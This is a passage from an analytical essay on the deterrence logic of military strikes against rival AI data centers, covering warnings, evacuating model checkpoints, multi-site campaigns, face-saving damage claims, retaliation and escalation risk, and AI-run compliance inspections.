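Putting data centers in remote places, as Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend, would help because fewer people would die and fewer bystanders would film the damage. But large data centers need staff even in a desert, and the surest way to spare those workers would be a warning like the one that probably saved lives at al-Asad.

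A warning would also help save the model. Over a connection that carries 100 gigabits per second, a two-terabyte copy takes

(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte) ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 160 seconds.

A warning could give the defender time to start sending a recent model checkpoint to another city before the first missile arrived, though the chips would have to stay. This would matter little to an attacker who wanted to punish, but it would partly defeat a strike meant to stop a project, so an attacker with that aim has a reason to give no warning and accept more deaths.

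By MAIM's logic, American data centers could be targets too. The United States is a few months ahead in AI, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Stokes cites, so China would have more reason to fear being left behind. An American president would find it very hard to play down a Chinese strike on a data center in Texas. He could say, perhaps truthfully, that the company had data centers in other states and that American AI was still ahead. But residents would film the fire, reporters would name the dead, and rivals in Congress would ask why he hadn't responded to a foreign missile landing in the United States.

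The Gulf attacks offer little reassurance, because Amazon's sites were in third countries. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that most American and Chinese data centers will be on home soil, which should protect them from all but the most aggressive attacks. Any attack on them would therefore also be an attack on the homeland of a nuclear power.

### A campaign against many sites

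One strike would probably not stop a national AI effort that had spare computing power. An attacker determined to stop it might therefore plan to hit dozens of sites over days or weeks. Its aircraft and missiles would have to get through air defenses many times, so it would have strong military reasons to attack those defenses too. India chose not to attack Pakistan's air defenses on May 7, 2025, so that it could say it had hit only militants. The United States could hardly make a similar claim after bombing Chinese radars and missile batteries.

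Doubt about the damage would shrink as well. Suppose outsiders' estimates for 16 sites of equal size are each off by about 40 percent, and the errors are independent. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the error in the total is only about

40 ÷ √16 = 10 percent.

This averaging would not help with errors that affect the whole estimate, such as a hidden reserve of chips. But the owner would have fewer idle machines to switch to after each strike. Ordinary people would notice the loss too, because many of the same sites would be running the AI services they use. The Modern War Institute raises the possibility that a large part of a country's economy will come to depend on a few dozen very large sites. If those stopped working, the public would know the loss was serious without seeing satellite images.

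In the invented example, nobody could believe that the loss was below 35 percent, and Beijing could dismiss only 6. It might tell its people that the country had survived and hurt the attacker, as Iran did in April 2026. But that claim would depend on China's retaliation, so the campaign could not end quietly with China playing down the damage. Washington could say that it had crippled a dangerous program, but it would then have to explain any Chinese AI that appeared the following year.

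### When the attacker needs the strike to work

In the third row of the table, one strike meant to stop a project, both governments can declare success even if the strike fails. Washington needs to claim a loss of 10 percent, and it can because the public can believe a figure as high as 12 percent. Beijing can claim the loss was 3 percent. If the strike must actually destroy 10 percent to slow the project enough but destroys only 4 percent, both governments can still make these claims while the project Washington feared keeps running.

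If the true loss is 11 percent, Washington has what it wanted, and Beijing can still save face as long as nobody proves the figure. A proven loss of 11 percent would be almost twice what Beijing can dismiss. The damage therefore has to be large enough to satisfy the attacker's planners, but the victim must still be able to deny it to everyone else. An attacker that wants only to punish doesn't also need to satisfy its planners that the damage was large enough.

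Beijing would say that little was lost in both cases, since the statement saves face whether or not it is true. It therefore tells Washington almost nothing about the project. Suppose American analysts think there is a 40 percent chance that the project survived, that a rival AGI would cost the United States 100 points, and that a second strike would cost 25 points in retaliation and added danger. If the second strike were certain to succeed, it would be worth making whenever

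chance that the project survived × cost of the rival's AGI > cost of another strike.

Here 0.4 × 100 is 40, which is more than 25, so the attacker strikes again. It would stop only if it thought the chance of survival was below 25 percent.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the second strike had only a 60 percent chance of succeeding, its expected benefit would fall from 40 points to 24, and stopping would be slightly better. Stopping is also better if a rival's AGI would mean a loss of 50 points instead of 100, because even a certain success would then be worth only 20. The critics' arguments matter here because they make the feared loss smaller. Delaney doubts that nuclear deterrence can be overcome, Frelinger and Mueller offer a plan for resilience, and Stokes writes in the CNAS summary that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance.

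But a government that has already bombed a nuclear power has probably rejected those arguments. It attacked because it thought the rival's AI was worse than the risk of war, and it would still think so while it didn't know whether the project had survived. American hawks who want another attack could also support their case by quoting Beijing's claims that training continues.

### Retaliation, private knowledge and inspections

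China could retaliate and present the retaliation as a victory, as Iran did at Al Udeid, which would make the original loss easier to accept. It might warn the Americans and then strike an evacuated base or an unoccupied American data center in Asia, the first kind of target Hu suggests. Many such targets are in countries allied with the United States, so even a limited reply could bring in another government with its own public to satisfy.

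Hu's second suggestion is far more dangerous. American satellites would detect an intercontinental missile soon after launch, but nobody in Washington could be sure before it landed that the warhead was conventional. The president would have perhaps half an hour to decide how to respond. That doubt makes a nuclear response more likely, and China would have to convince Washington that the warhead was conventional while the two countries were already attacking each other.

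Even a restrained exchange would not reduce the attacker's fear of the project. Both governments could declare victory immediately, but American analysts would still watch for signs that training had restarted. The calm after the strikes on Iran's nuclear program lasted only eight months.

The best counterargument is that the attacker may know much more than the public. To justify a strike, Washington would need to know what the project was doing and how close it was to success. It might then use the same spies or intercepted messages to learn how many machines had survived the strike, and whether the model had. An American president who privately knew that the strike had worked could let Beijing deny the damage.

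This is possible and could allow a stable ending, but counting on it would be unwise because the attack itself would damage the attacker's sources. China would look for informers, change its networks and perhaps move the remaining work to a site American intelligence had never found. Good intelligence didn't produce quick agreement over Fordow either. And an attacker who knows that the project is delayed still wouldn't know how long the delay will last, so the question returns as soon as new chips arrive.

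Beijing could also tell Washington privately that the strike had ended the project, while telling its own people that nothing important had been lost. But it would have a reason to exaggerate the damage in private to avoid a second attack. Washington would have grounds to distrust both messages.

A private inspection might solve this. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, by Hendrycks and others, describes checks in which an AI examines a project's code and reports only whether it complies with an agreement. The paper proposes these checks as a way to avoid attacks, but similar ones could help end an attack. Washington would learn that the project had stopped, and Beijing would not have to reveal how much it had lost. Both sides would have to trust the inspecting AI, and it would need access to every site where the work might continue, including sites that China had never disclosed. These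 terms would be easier to negotiate in peacetime. After an attack, China might keep inspectors out to have something to bargain with, as Iran did.
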